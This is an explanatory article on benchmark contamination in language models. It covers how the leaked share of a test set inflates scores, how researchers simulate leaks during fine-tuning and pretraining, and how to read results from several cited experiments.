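# How the share of leaked benchmark data changes test scores, and what the spread across leak levels shows

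## What does it mean for part of a benchmark to be contaminated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. The comparison depends on the models not having seen the questions before. A benchmark is contaminated when any of its questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, and researchers cannot tell recall from ability by the score alone. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare this to an exam on which two students both get 92%, one by working through every question and the other after seeing the answer key.

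Leakage is usually partial. A model may have trained on 5% of a test or on most of it, and anyone deciding how far to trust its score needs to know how the leaked share affects that score.

### Benchmarks, splits and scores

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary, unchanging benchmark as having three parts: input prompts, expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares a model's outputs with the expected ones. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is a typical example. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, the model writes the rest, and the scoring function runs tests on the result.

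Benchmark items can enter a language model's training at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. The mid-sized models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, were trained on 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning then continues training on a far smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as instructions paired with good responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

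Many benchmarks have two parts. The training split is a set of items, with answers, published for models to learn from. The test split is for scoring. One emotion-recognition benchmark, for instance, has 3,257 labelled tweets for training and 1,421 for testing, and the model has to label each as joy, optimism, sadness or anger. It is one of five tasks that *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used in its contamination experiments. Where no split exists, researchers sometimes make one. *EMMA* (2026), which presents a memory system for groups of AI agents, divided the 104 tasks in the KramaBench benchmark into 28 for training and 76 for scoring.

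The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. Accuracy can flatter a model when some labels are much more common than others, and macro F1 corrects for that. For each label, precision P is the fraction of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall R is the fraction of the items truly carrying the label that the model finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

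and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. Take 100 tweets, 40 of them ironic, and a model that answers "not irony" every time. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "not irony" and 0 for "irony", so its macro F1 is only 37.5%. Zhao and colleagues report macro F1 on all five tasks. For code, the usual score is Pass@1, the probability that a single attempt by the model passes all the tests, which evaluators often estimate by averaging over several attempts per problem.

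### The contamination share

The contamination share is the fraction of the test that has leaked:

α = (leaked test items) / (all test items).

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model trained on 200 of them. Then α is 20%, the 200 are the seen items, and the other 800 are the unseen items. Suppose the model would have scored 60% without the leak. If it recalls all 200 leaked answers and still gets 60% of the rest right, it has 680 right answers and scores 68%. If it learned nothing usable from the leaked text, it still scores 60%. Inflation is the measured score minus the score the same model would have had without contamination, so a 20% share in this example could produce an inflation of eight points or zero.

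The share of leaked questions, α, does not account for repetition. If 200 questions from a 1,000-question benchmark leak, α is 20% whether each question appears in the training data once or five times, even though five copies of each make 1,000 leaked passages instead of 200. The number of copies is therefore a separate quantity, which Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) use as their measure of contamination strength in *When Benchmarks Leak*. They put each leaked item into the training data one, three or five times.

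The share also doesn't show whether the answers leaked along with the questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for exact strings in web-scale text, looked for benchmark questions in several large corpora and used a language model to classify the matches. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web text, 82.6% of the leaked questions appeared next to their answers in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In a web crawl from January 2025, 30.2% appeared without an answer.

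Whether a leak includes labels seems to matter a good deal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on test items with their labels, average macro F1 over the five tasks rose by 12 to 31 points, depending on the model. When they leaked the text without the labels, the averages changed by between −2.8 and +0.1 points. Some of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was a tenth as high in the text-only runs on four of the five tasks.

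Contamination also varies by when in training the leak happened. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data, the last material the model trained on. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before that stage and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles are the likely cause of the rise. This is plausible, but the evidence is the timing, and the same stage also trained the model on a great deal of other material. If the puzzles had appeared early in pretraining, the model would have trained on trillions of tokens of other text after them, and the effect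 on its score might have been different.

### Exact copies, paraphrases and fresh items

The number of leaked items in a benchmark depends on what counts as a leak. Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination. In exact contamination, the training data contain copies of test items. In semantic-level contamination, they contain reworded items with the same meaning, such as paraphrases. In domain-level contamination, they contain no test items in any wording, but they do contain other items from the same source, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark.

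Their experiments give a rough idea of how much each level can affect test scores. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general instructions mixed with three copies of each leaked item, and compared it with a clean control. The control was the same starting model, fine-tuned on the same number of samples but with no benchmark items. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

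| Kind of match | TruthfulQA, clean control | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean control | MMLU, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Paraphrases | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Fresh items from the same source | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Changing the wording hardly reduced the effect. Fresh items raised the TruthfulQA score by 59 points and the MMLU score by 7. A likely reason is that TruthfulQA questions share a pattern, in which the popular belief is usually the wrong answer. A model can learn this pattern from some of the questions and apply it to the others, whereas in MMLU an anatomy question helps little with one about contract law.

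Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. Chen and colleagues count rephrased test items, but note that this is still debated because it is hard to separate recall from reasoning on them. Angulo and colleagues group paraphrases with exact copies because keeping the test private would have prevented both. They treat familiarity with a benchmark's general pattern as a different problem because a private test doesn't prevent it. Spiesberger and colleagues use the broadest definition of the three and count any training item that would teach a model enough to solve the test item, including a more general problem with the same solution. By that standard, every problem in MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises, has a duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

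The choice directly affects α. Exact copies and paraphrases correspond to particular test items, so a researcher can count them. Fresh items don't correspond to any test item, so the contamination share of the scored items in the bottom row of the table is zero, even though the TruthfulQA score more than tripled.

### Training on the training split

A published training split is this kind of material. By Chai and colleagues' definition, a model trained on one has domain-level contamination, yet benchmark makers publish training splits for people to use, and training on them is normal in much of machine learning. *EMMA*, for example, trained every system it compared on the same 90 training tasks from the AppWorld benchmark and scored them on its separate test sets of 168 and 417 tasks. The scores measure how well each system does the job after learning from those examples.

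Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to data as contamination only when it lets a system achieve its score through something other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. People usually read a general-purpose model's result on an emotion benchmark as a measure of how well it understands emotion in text without special preparation. Suppose one model has trained on the 3,257 labelled tweets and a rival has not. The first has had practice with the four permitted labels, the answer format and the annotators' habits in borderline cases. Some of the gap between the two scores then reflects that practice, even if neither model has seen any test tweets.

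Leaked test data and leaked training data should be considered separately. A leaked test item can give the model the answer to a question it will face, while a leaked training item gives it practice on questions of the same kind, so a change in score means something different in each case. Each split has its own contamination share. An experiment can vary one or both, and Zhao and colleagues varied both.

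### Why the leak is usually partial

Test items mostly reach the web, and then the training data, by separate routes. *Infini-gram mini* traces several. Some benchmarks, such as the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, took their questions from public web pages. Online quizzes and later benchmarks reuse questions from older ones. Blog posts and research papers quote an item or two as an illustration. These routes would not normally leak a whole test. The paper's search of DCLM-baseline, a training corpus, found 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions and 32.6% of one from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, but only 0.2% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

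Developers also filter their training data, but the filters catch only some benchmark items. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, describes a procedure that looks for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and for similar meaning, then uses another AI model to check suspicious pairs. Many filters look only for shared wording. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters, and no single one removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they had found.

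Some leaks are nearly complete. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested pretrained models by giving them a test question and letting them keep writing after they answered it. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, continued through HumanEval in the original order and even reproduced a misspelling of "example". Over many runs, it wrote out 96.3% of the problems with their reference solutions. It reproduced only 6.9% of MMLU.

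All such figures depend on the matching rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, another model in that study, reproduced 22.0% of HumanEval's questions, but only 9.1% if the reference solution has to match as well. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's questions with a larger set of tests, the same requirement cuts the ERNIE model's share from 98.8% to 6.1%. The detection method can matter as much as the matching rule. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions by searching the web for their text and answers. On the same questions, they flagged an average of 72.5% by asking six models to fill in a missing word or answer option. The higher figure probably includes some good guesses, since models can often infer a missing word from context.

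Even if everyone agreed on what share of a benchmark had leaked, that figure would be of limited use without some knowledge of how a leak of that size affects scores. How does the score change as the contaminated share rises from 0% to 100%? And when researchers measure the effect at several shares and report the spread of the results, as Zhao and colleagues do with a standard deviation, how can that spread help someone decide whether to rely on the benchmark?

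## How do researchers set the contamination level in an experiment?

Outsiders rarely know exactly which benchmark items a model has seen, so researchers create their own leaks to learn how they affect scores. They add some items to a model's training data and compare its scores with those of a model that never saw them. A sweep repeats this at several contamination levels. The designs differ mainly in whether researchers add the items during fine-tuning or pretraining, and in whether they vary the share of the test that leaks or the number of copies.

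### Fine-tuning on a chosen share

Zhao and colleagues leaked items during fine-tuning, which takes little compute because the model has already learned language. They used eight open models of 6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, all already trained to follow instructions. In three of their five tasks, the model reads tweets to identify an emotion, detect irony, or decide whether the writer favours or opposes a named target. In the other two, it reads pairs of sentences and decides whether they mean the same thing (MRPC) or whether the second follows from the first (RTE).

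For each task, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of one split, with the correct labels, and measured macro F1. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, so each model was trained on every leaked item three times, whatever the share. Because the wording of a prompt can shift a score, they wrote three prompts per task and averaged the results.

To save computing power, they fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, their setting trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. That seems to be enough for a model to absorb a test. In *Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024) leaked a set of maths word problems to Llama-2-7B. Its score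 rose from 14.6% to 43.6% with LoRA, and to 42.0% when they trained all the weights.

### What δ1 and δ2 measure

Zhao and colleagues summarise their experiments with two differences in macro F1. One is the test-only gain,

δ1 = P_test − P_zero,

where P_zero is the model's score before any fine-tuning and P_test is its score after fine-tuning on test items alone. Llama2-13B had the largest δ1 of all, on irony. It started at 43.3, when random answers to a two-way question would score around 50, and gained 52.5 points after training on the whole test split. Much of that is probably recall. But a model that starts below chance also has a lot to learn about how to do the task and which answers it may give, and it can learn that from any labelled examples. δ1 counts both kinds of improvement.

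The added test gain is meant to remove the practice:

δ2 = P_train+test − P_train.

δ2 compares two models that have both trained on the training split, only one of which has also trained on the test split. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider it the more reliable indicator of contamination. For Llama2-13B on irony, δ2 is 8.0 points. δ2 doesn't measure only recall either, because test items also give the model practice, which matters more when it has had little from the training split.

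The δ1 sweep varies the test share from 20% to 100%, and the model sees no training items. The δ2 sweep varies the training share from 20% to 100%, while the contaminated model always trains on the whole test split. A δ2 value labelled "20%" therefore describes a complete test leak to a model that has also trained on 20% of the training split. With no training items, P_train would equal P_zero and P_train+test would equal P_test, so δ2 at a training share of 0% would equal δ1 at a test share of 100%.

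### Did the models train on the original items or the rewritten ones?

Zhao and colleagues also report δ1 and δ2 for two rewritten versions of each benchmark. One rewords the items, and the other also replaces some of their facts with material from recent news. The interpretation of these figures depends on which version the models trained on. If they trained on the originals, a small gain on the rewritten items means that memorised answers don't carry over well. If they trained on the rewritten items, a small gain would mean that even a direct leak of the new test hardly helps, which would be a much stronger result.

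Earlier studies trained models on the original benchmark items. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) describes fine-tuning a model on one split of a dataset, then scoring it on those items, a different split, and rewritten versions of the items it had seen. Ying and colleagues scored their contaminated models on the original problems and on newly generated imitations. Their Llama-2-7B model gained 29 points on the original maths problems but only 3 on the imitations.

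Zhao and colleagues very probably trained their models on the original benchmark items, although the main text of their paper doesn't settle this. It cites Ying and colleagues for both the metric and the simulated leak. An appendix describes the usual measure as the gap in a contaminated model's performance "before and after data updates", and introduces δ1 as a similar measure. The results fit this reading. After a full leak, Qwen2.5-14B gained 20.0 points on the original MRPC items and lost 4.7 on the version with new facts. Fine-tuning on labelled items would not normally make a model worse at those same items.

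### Pretraining a separate model for each level

In a fine-tuning experiment, the leaked items are among the last things a model learns before the test, whereas a leak in pretraining is mixed with far more ordinary text. To study pretraining leaks under tight control, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) pretrained dozens of small models from scratch. It used the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems and is about 1.4 million tokens long with solutions. The training data included 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the whole set. The share of the test set that leaked was therefore always 0% or 100%, and the number of copies set the contamination level.

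They tried five model sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, and trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio is a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The leaked copies replaced ordinary web text, so the total stayed the same:

ordinary text = total tokens − R × 1.4 million,

where R is the number of copies. The largest model had a total of about 6.9 billion tokens. One copy of the test took up 0.02% of that, and 3,162 copies took up about 64%. For the smallest model, with 680 million tokens, even 1,000 copies would not have fitted.

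Fixing the total amount of training text solves one problem but creates a smaller one, because the benchmark copies replace ordinary text. The model with 3,162 copies was trained on only about a third as much ordinary text as its clean counterpart, so the missing text also affects its score. At ten copies, this hardly matters for the largest model.

When a whole test leaks, no unseen items are left for comparison, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested models on two altered versions, one with reworded problems and one with changed numbers. Scores on both fell to the level of uncontaminated models, which is good evidence that the gains came from recall. The researchers also found that the scoring software gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%, so a model that reproduced every solution exactly would have appeared to level off at that score. They worked with the developers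 to fix the software before reporting their results.

The main weakness is that each contamination level requires its own pretraining run, which takes a lot of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

### Leaking several doses in one training run

Researchers can test several contamination levels in a single model by leaking different questions different numbers of times. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and divided them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. One group of 10,000 questions was held out of the training data. Questions in the other groups appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on the group, at random positions in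 the text. The effect of each contamination level is the model's accuracy on that group minus its accuracy on the held-out questions. A model with 350 million parameters got 44.7% of the held-out questions right and 55.7% of those it had seen four times.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this design "cheaper but messier". It depends on two assumptions, and researchers can check both.

The held-out score is a fair baseline only if leaking one question doesn't help a model answer another. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". If one of the pair leaks and the other is held out, the held-out score rises too and the measured effect shrinks. The researchers removed such pairs aggressively, dropping 29,756 of the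 33,410 questions in one benchmark. A heavily contaminated model then scored 42.2% on the 10,000 held-out questions and a clean one scored 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for research on memorisation, provides a similar check. Its developers inserted test items into pretraining data different numbers of times and trained standard models without them. On items with no inserted copies, the contaminated models mostly did no better than the standard ones, apart from small gains on two benchmarks.

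The assumption that a leak doesn't affect scores on unseen questions can fail badly in fine-tuning. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, the leak raised the score on unseen TruthfulQA questions almost as much as on leaked ones. Had they used the unseen questions as their baseline, they would have missed most of the inflation.

The groups of questions must also be equally hard, or a difference in difficulty will look like an effect of the contamination level. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, seem to have had this problem when they repeated the experiment as part of a larger one. They leaked some questions early in training and measured the remaining effect much later. It was still statistically significant for the questions with the fewest copies and for those with the most, but not for those in between. They suspect that the groups differed systematically from the start.

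Random assignment makes large differences between groups unlikely but can't rule out small ones, and the effects of a few copies are also small. Bordt and colleagues left out single copies because the effect was often only one or two points, about their margin of error. Researchers can correct for differences between groups by also testing a clean model on every group and subtracting its scores. Bordt and Pawelczyk already had a suitable model, trained in the same way on the same 210 billion tokens except for the 1.8% that their experiments changed. Researchers can also train a second model with the doses swapped between groups.

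Researchers can also start from a partly trained model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four whole benchmarks into the training of existing OLMo models and used the original training runs as the clean baseline. Continuing to train the 7-billion-parameter model still took six weeks on four H100s, which are high-end AI chips.

### When the share and the amount of training rise together

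Keeping the total amount of training data fixed matters in fine-tuning too, but Zhao and colleagues' sweeps don't do this. RTE is the simplest example. Its test split has 277 items and its training split has 2,490. Training went through the data three times, and each step, or weight update, used two items. A 20% leak is about 55 items, which gives about 83 steps, while a full leak gives about 415.

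| Share of the varied split | δ1 sweep: steps on test items | δ2 sweep: steps without the test | δ2 sweep: steps with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83 | 747 | 1,162 |
| 40% | 166 | 1,494 | 1,909 |
| 60% | 249 | 2,241 | 2,656 |
| 80% | 332 | 2,988 | 3,403 |
| 100% | 415 | 3,735 | 4,150 |

In the δ1 sweep, a model with the full leak has trained on five times as many test answers as one with a 20% leak. It has also had five times as much training in the task and the answer format. If δ1 rises with the leaked share, either could be the reason, and the measurements don't show how much each contributed. A model might do better after 415 steps than after 83 even if none of the examples came from the test.

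The δ2 sweep has a milder version of the same problem. Adding the test always adds about 415 steps, which is 56% more training when the training share is 20% but only 11% more when it is 100%. Some of the change in δ2 across levels could therefore come from this shrinking percentage increase in training time.

Comparisons between models have a related weakness, because on the other four tasks Zhao and colleagues used smaller batches for larger models, presumably to fit them into memory. Qwen2.5-7B processed eight items per step and Qwen2.5-14B two, at the same learning rate. On the full emotion test, that works out to about 530 steps for the smaller model and 2,130 for the larger. A bigger gain for the larger model might partly come from the extra steps.

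A clean control like Chai and colleagues' removes the difference in training time, because both models train on the same number of samples. The same method works for a sweep of leak levels if general instructions fill the rest of each training set. Suppose every RTE model trains on 1,000 samples per epoch. When 20% of the test items are leaked, the samples are 55 test items and 945 general instructions. When all are leaked, they are 277 test items and 723 instructions. Every model trains for 1,500 steps, including a control trained on 1,000 instructions. Any difference between levels then has to come from what the samples contain.

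A control trained on general instructions still doesn't separate recall from practice, because those instructions teach a model little about RTE. A stricter control would replace the leaked test items with items from the training split. One model would train on 277 test items and the other on 277 training items, each mixed with 723 instructions. Both would get the same number of steps and about the same practice, but only one would have trained on the test answers. The general control is right for measuring total inflation, and the stricter one is better for measuring how much of it is recall.

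### Samples, repeats and separate scores

Even with training time fixed, the result at 20% leakage depends on which items leaked. Researchers can draw nested samples, in which the 40% sample contains the whole 20% sample. Neighbouring levels then differ only by the added items, which gives a smoother curve, but an unusual first sample affects every level. Independent samples avoid that problem but add noise between levels. A good compromise is to draw several nested series and average them. Zhao and colleagues say only that they sampled the test set at different proportions.

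Training is also random in other ways, such as the order of the items and the starting values of the LoRA weights. Repeating each level with several random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices, shows how much a result varies by chance. Zhao and colleagues report no such repeats, but they give the result of a full test leak twice, once for each model and once as an eight-model average at the end of the sweep. The average of the individual results should match the sweep result. On RTE, both give a δ1 of 15.1, but on irony the individual results average 36.8 and the sweep gives 42.0.

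The paper doesn't explain the gap, which may come from an unreported difference in the set-up. Whatever its cause, the gap is larger than the 4.1-point rise between a 40% and a 100% leak in the irony sweep, so small differences between levels on that task aren't very reliable.

A sweep also needs a 0% level trained the same way as the others. Zhao and colleagues' δ1 starts from a model with no fine-tuning, so the step from 0% to 20% includes any gain from fine-tuning itself. Their lowest nonzero share, 20%, is also fairly high. Researchers have measured some leaks in real training data that cover only a few percent of a benchmark, and this sweep gives little information about leaks that small.

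Finally, seen and unseen items need separate scores. In the earlier example, a model went from 60% to 68% by recalling every leaked answer. A model that recalled nothing but improved through practice to 68% on both seen and unseen items would get the same overall score. Only the second model would keep its gain on a fresh test. Chai and colleagues report the two scores separately, as do Bordt and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues report one combined score.

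These precautions take a lot of compute. The δ1 sweep already requires 200 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of five shares, eight models and five tasks. Adding a proper 0% level and running everything with three seeds would bring that to 720.

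## How does the score change as more of the test set is leaked?

In the sweep by Zhao and colleagues, scores rose with each increase in the share of the test leaked, and rose fastest at the start. Models that trained on a fifth of a test gained about half as much, on average, as models that trained on all of it. This ratio varied widely between tasks, mainly because training on some questions can also help a model answer the others.

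### The gain at five shares

The table gives the test-only gain, δ1, on the original benchmarks. Each figure is an average over eight models, in points of macro F1.

| Share of test leaked | Emotion | Irony | Stance | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.52 | 31.09 | 20.39 | 6.69 | 4.80 | 13.30 |
| 40% | 6.91 | 37.84 | 25.00 | 12.49 | 7.58 | 17.96 |
| 60% | 8.68 | 40.00 | 27.86 | 16.00 | 10.57 | 20.62 |
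| 80% | 11.55 | 41.11 | 30.70 | 19.03 | 12.96 | 23.07 |
| 100% | 13.31 | 41.98 | 32.71 | 21.68 | 15.08 | 24.95 |

The average gain with 20% of the test leaked is 53% of the gain with all of it leaked. Each further fifth adds less than the one before: 4.7 points, then 2.7, 2.5 and 1.9. Zhao and colleagues attribute the upward trend to memorisation, which grows as more of the test leaks. But memorisation alone doesn't explain why the gains shrink. If models only recalled the leaked items, and did so equally well at every leak level, each fifth would add about five points.

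How early the gain comes varies a lot by task. With 20% of the test set leaked, models already had 74% of their final gain on irony and 62% on stance. They had 26% on emotion, 31% on MRPC and 32% on RTE, much closer to the 20% that a straight line would give. Irony and stance account for over three quarters of the average gain at the 20% level, so they are the main reason the average curve starts steeply.

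These two tasks also left the most room for improvement. Before fine-tuning, the eight models averaged 58.7 on irony and 57.6 on stance, but 81.4 on RTE. The number of leaked examples differed too, since a fifth of the irony test is 157 tweets and a fifth of RTE is only 55 sentence pairs.

On irony, the full-leak gain of 42.0 points and the starting average of 58.7 add up to more than 100, the maximum macro F1. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the sweep must have used a lower starting score than the one in the paper's zero-shot table. A lower starting score may also explain the five-point gap between the sweep and the model-by-model results on irony. If it accounts for the whole gap, the irony gain at 20% is about 26 points instead of 31. The same correction on every task lowers the average gain at 20% from 53% of the final gain to 48%. It doesn't affect the steps from 20% to 100%, because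 the starting score cancels out when one level is subtracted from another.

### Separating seen and unseen items

A simple formula helps to explain these curves. Let p be the contamination share (α in the earlier examples), A_seen the accuracy on leaked items, and A_unseen the accuracy on the rest. The score on the whole test is

S(p) = p · A_seen(p) + (1 − p) · A_unseen(p).

This is a weighted average. Chai and colleagues derive a more general version for evaluators who try to filter out leaked items before scoring. It reduces to this average when nobody filters.

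Both accuracies can change with p, because a model that trains on more of the test learns more from it. If they stay fixed, the formula becomes

S(p) = A_unseen + p · (A_seen − A_unseen),

which is a straight line. The line starts at A_unseen and rises to A_seen. If the leaked items don't help with the others, A_unseen equals the clean score and the line starts there. If they do help, the line starts higher.

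In the earlier example, a clean model scores 60% on a test of 1,000 questions, and a model that perfectly recalls 200 leaked answers scores 68%. If training on those 200 questions also raises accuracy on the other 800 from 60% to 70%, the score becomes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%. The inflation doubles from 8 to 16 points, although the leaked share is still 20% and the model recalls no more answers.

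With no leak, the score equals the clean score. So when leaked items help with unseen ones, the real curve must climb from the clean score to the higher line as the first items leak, which makes it steep at first and gentler afterward. The steep part ends earlier if the model needs fewer examples to learn what the questions have in common.

Irony seems to follow this pattern. The formula is exact for accuracy and only approximate for macro F1, which isn't an average over items, but it is good enough for a rough check. At a 20% share, perfect recall of the leaked tweets could add at most 0.2 × (100 − 58.7), or 8.3 points. The measured gain was 31 points, or about 26 with the corrected starting score, so at least 17 points must have come from tweets the models hadn't trained on. The models' score on those tweets must have risen from about 59 to at least 81.

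On RTE, perfect recall could account for at most 3.7 points of the measured 4.8-point gain, so the models may have improved very little on the unseen pairs. On emotion, recall could account for the whole gain. Over all five tasks, perfect recall could add 6.3 points at the 20% level, about half of the measured 13.3.

Much of the early gain on irony therefore probably comes from practice at the task. Training on 157 labelled tweets from the training split instead might have raised the score on the unseen part of the test nearly as much.

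These limits show only how much recall could have contributed. To measure how much it did contribute, researchers have to score seen and unseen items separately.

### A worked example with murder mysteries

Spiesberger and colleagues used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The researchers split the mysteries into two halves of 125 and leaked one half during fine-tuning.

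Each leaked mystery appeared four times among 10,000 training examples. The researchers chose that rate to match real contamination, having estimated that about 4 in 10,000 examples in part of Olmo 3's training data duplicate any given MBPP problem in substance. The copies of 125 mysteries replaced 500 ordinary instructions. A clean control model trained on 10,000 ordinary instructions. A third model trained on 500 rewritten mysteries, four for each leaked one, with new stories and some changed clues but the same essential reasoning and answer. Each model trained for ten epochs and then answered every question 20 times.

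These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last column is the average of the two halves.

| Training | Leaked half | Other half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary instructions only | 60.4% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| With exact copies | 99.2% | 65.6% | 82.4% |
| With rewritten mysteries | 73.6% | 68.9% | 71.3% |

Half of the test leaked, so the 82.4% for exact copies is a measured result at p = 0.5. For other shares, the formula gives an illustration if both accuracies stay fixed. At p = 0.2,

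S = 0.2 × 99.2 + 0.8 × 65.6 = 72.3%.

This is the score the same trained model would get on a test in which a fifth of the mysteries came from the leaked half. A new experiment in which only a fifth leaked would probably give a lower score, because a model that trained on 50 mysteries instead of 125 would get less practice and probably score below 65.6% on the unleaked ones. If it did no better on those than the clean control's 59.0%, its total would be 67.0%. A real 20% leak would therefore probably give a score between 67% and 72%, assuming the model still recalled the leaked mysteries almost perfectly.

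Even the lower figure could change a ranking. A clean control based on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger model, scored 62.8% on the whole test. The clean Qwen3-8B scored three points lower, but a version with a 20% leak would beat the control.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. The half-leaked model scored 29.1 points higher than the model before any fine-tuning and 22.7 points higher than the clean control. The 6.4-point difference came from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, not from the leak. δ1 may include a similar improvement, but it may differ in size because Zhao and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and fine-tuned them on benchmark items alone.

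Exact copies raised accuracy by 38.8 points on the leaked half and 6.6 on the other half, relative to the clean control. The 6.6-point gain is fairly uncertain because it is based on 125 questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues don't report a significance test for it. There is better evidence that the rewritten mysteries helped with unseen ones, because they raised accuracy on the other half by 9.9 points and that difference was highly significant.

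For rewritten mysteries, the straight line is almost flat, going from 68.9% to 73.6%. With fixed accuracies, the inflation is therefore between 10 and 13 points whatever the share. Once the model has seen enough of these mysteries to learn the method, the number of test items with a rewritten version in the training data hardly affects the score.

Two other models had the same training. With exact copies, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the leaked half and 75.0% on the other half, where its clean control scored 63.3%, so its line starts almost 12 points above the clean score. Olmo-3-7B scored 75.5% on the leaked half but only 51.2% on the other half, almost the same as its clean control's 51.0%. A 20% leak of exact copies would imply about 5 points of inflation for Olmo, nearly all of it from recall.

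The score also depends on how long the model is trained. After five epochs, Qwen3-8B scored 71.9% on the leaked half of the test set and 58.5% on the other half. Five more epochs added 27 points on the leaked half and 7 on the other, so the curve became much steeper although the leaked share stayed the same.

### How much do unseen items gain?

In Chai and colleagues' experiments, the leak helped Mistral far more on unseen TruthfulQA questions than on unseen MMLU questions. Their Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models show the same contrast.

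The table shows each contaminated model's gain over its clean control, in percentage points, with three copies of each leaked item. The last two columns are illustrations calculated from the formula with fixed accuracies, because Chai and colleagues didn't vary the leaked share for these models.

| Benchmark and model | Gain on unseen items | Gain on seen items | Implied inflation at a 20% share | As a fraction of full-leak inflation |
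|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 59.2 | 68.9 | 61.1 | 89% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 31.3 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 79% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | 47.6 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 94% |
| MMLU, Mistral | 6.9 | 44.1 | 14.3 | 32% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 7.1 | 23.5 | 10.4 | 44% |
| MMLU, Llama 3 | 12.0 | 34.5 | 16.5 | 48% |

TruthfulQA resembles the irony task, where leaking a fifth of the test produced most of the final gain. MMLU is closer to RTE, although scores on MMLU's unseen questions also rose somewhat. An evaluator who learns that 20% of a benchmark has leaked therefore can't assume that the score inflation is a fifth of its maximum, because on a benchmark like TruthfulQA it could be close to the maximum.

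Repeating the leaked questions improved Mistral's recall of them but not its accuracy on unseen questions. With one, three and five copies, its accuracy on leaked MMLU questions was 61.7%, 89.2% and 99.5%. On unseen questions it was 49.2%, 47.5% and 46.3%, compared with 40.6% for the clean control, so one copy was enough for all of the gain. Repetition therefore raises the end of the straight line where every question is leaked and leaves the end where none are leaked roughly where it was.

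The gain on unseen questions can also vary for the same benchmark. In another set of experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Olmo 3's instruction-following version only on exact copies of half a benchmark. Each question came with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on MuSR rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the seen half and 87.3% on the unseen half. Because these scores were so close, the share of the test set leaked would make almost no difference to the overall score. But when exact copies made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data for Olmo's base model, its score on unseen mysteries didn't improve compared with the clean control.

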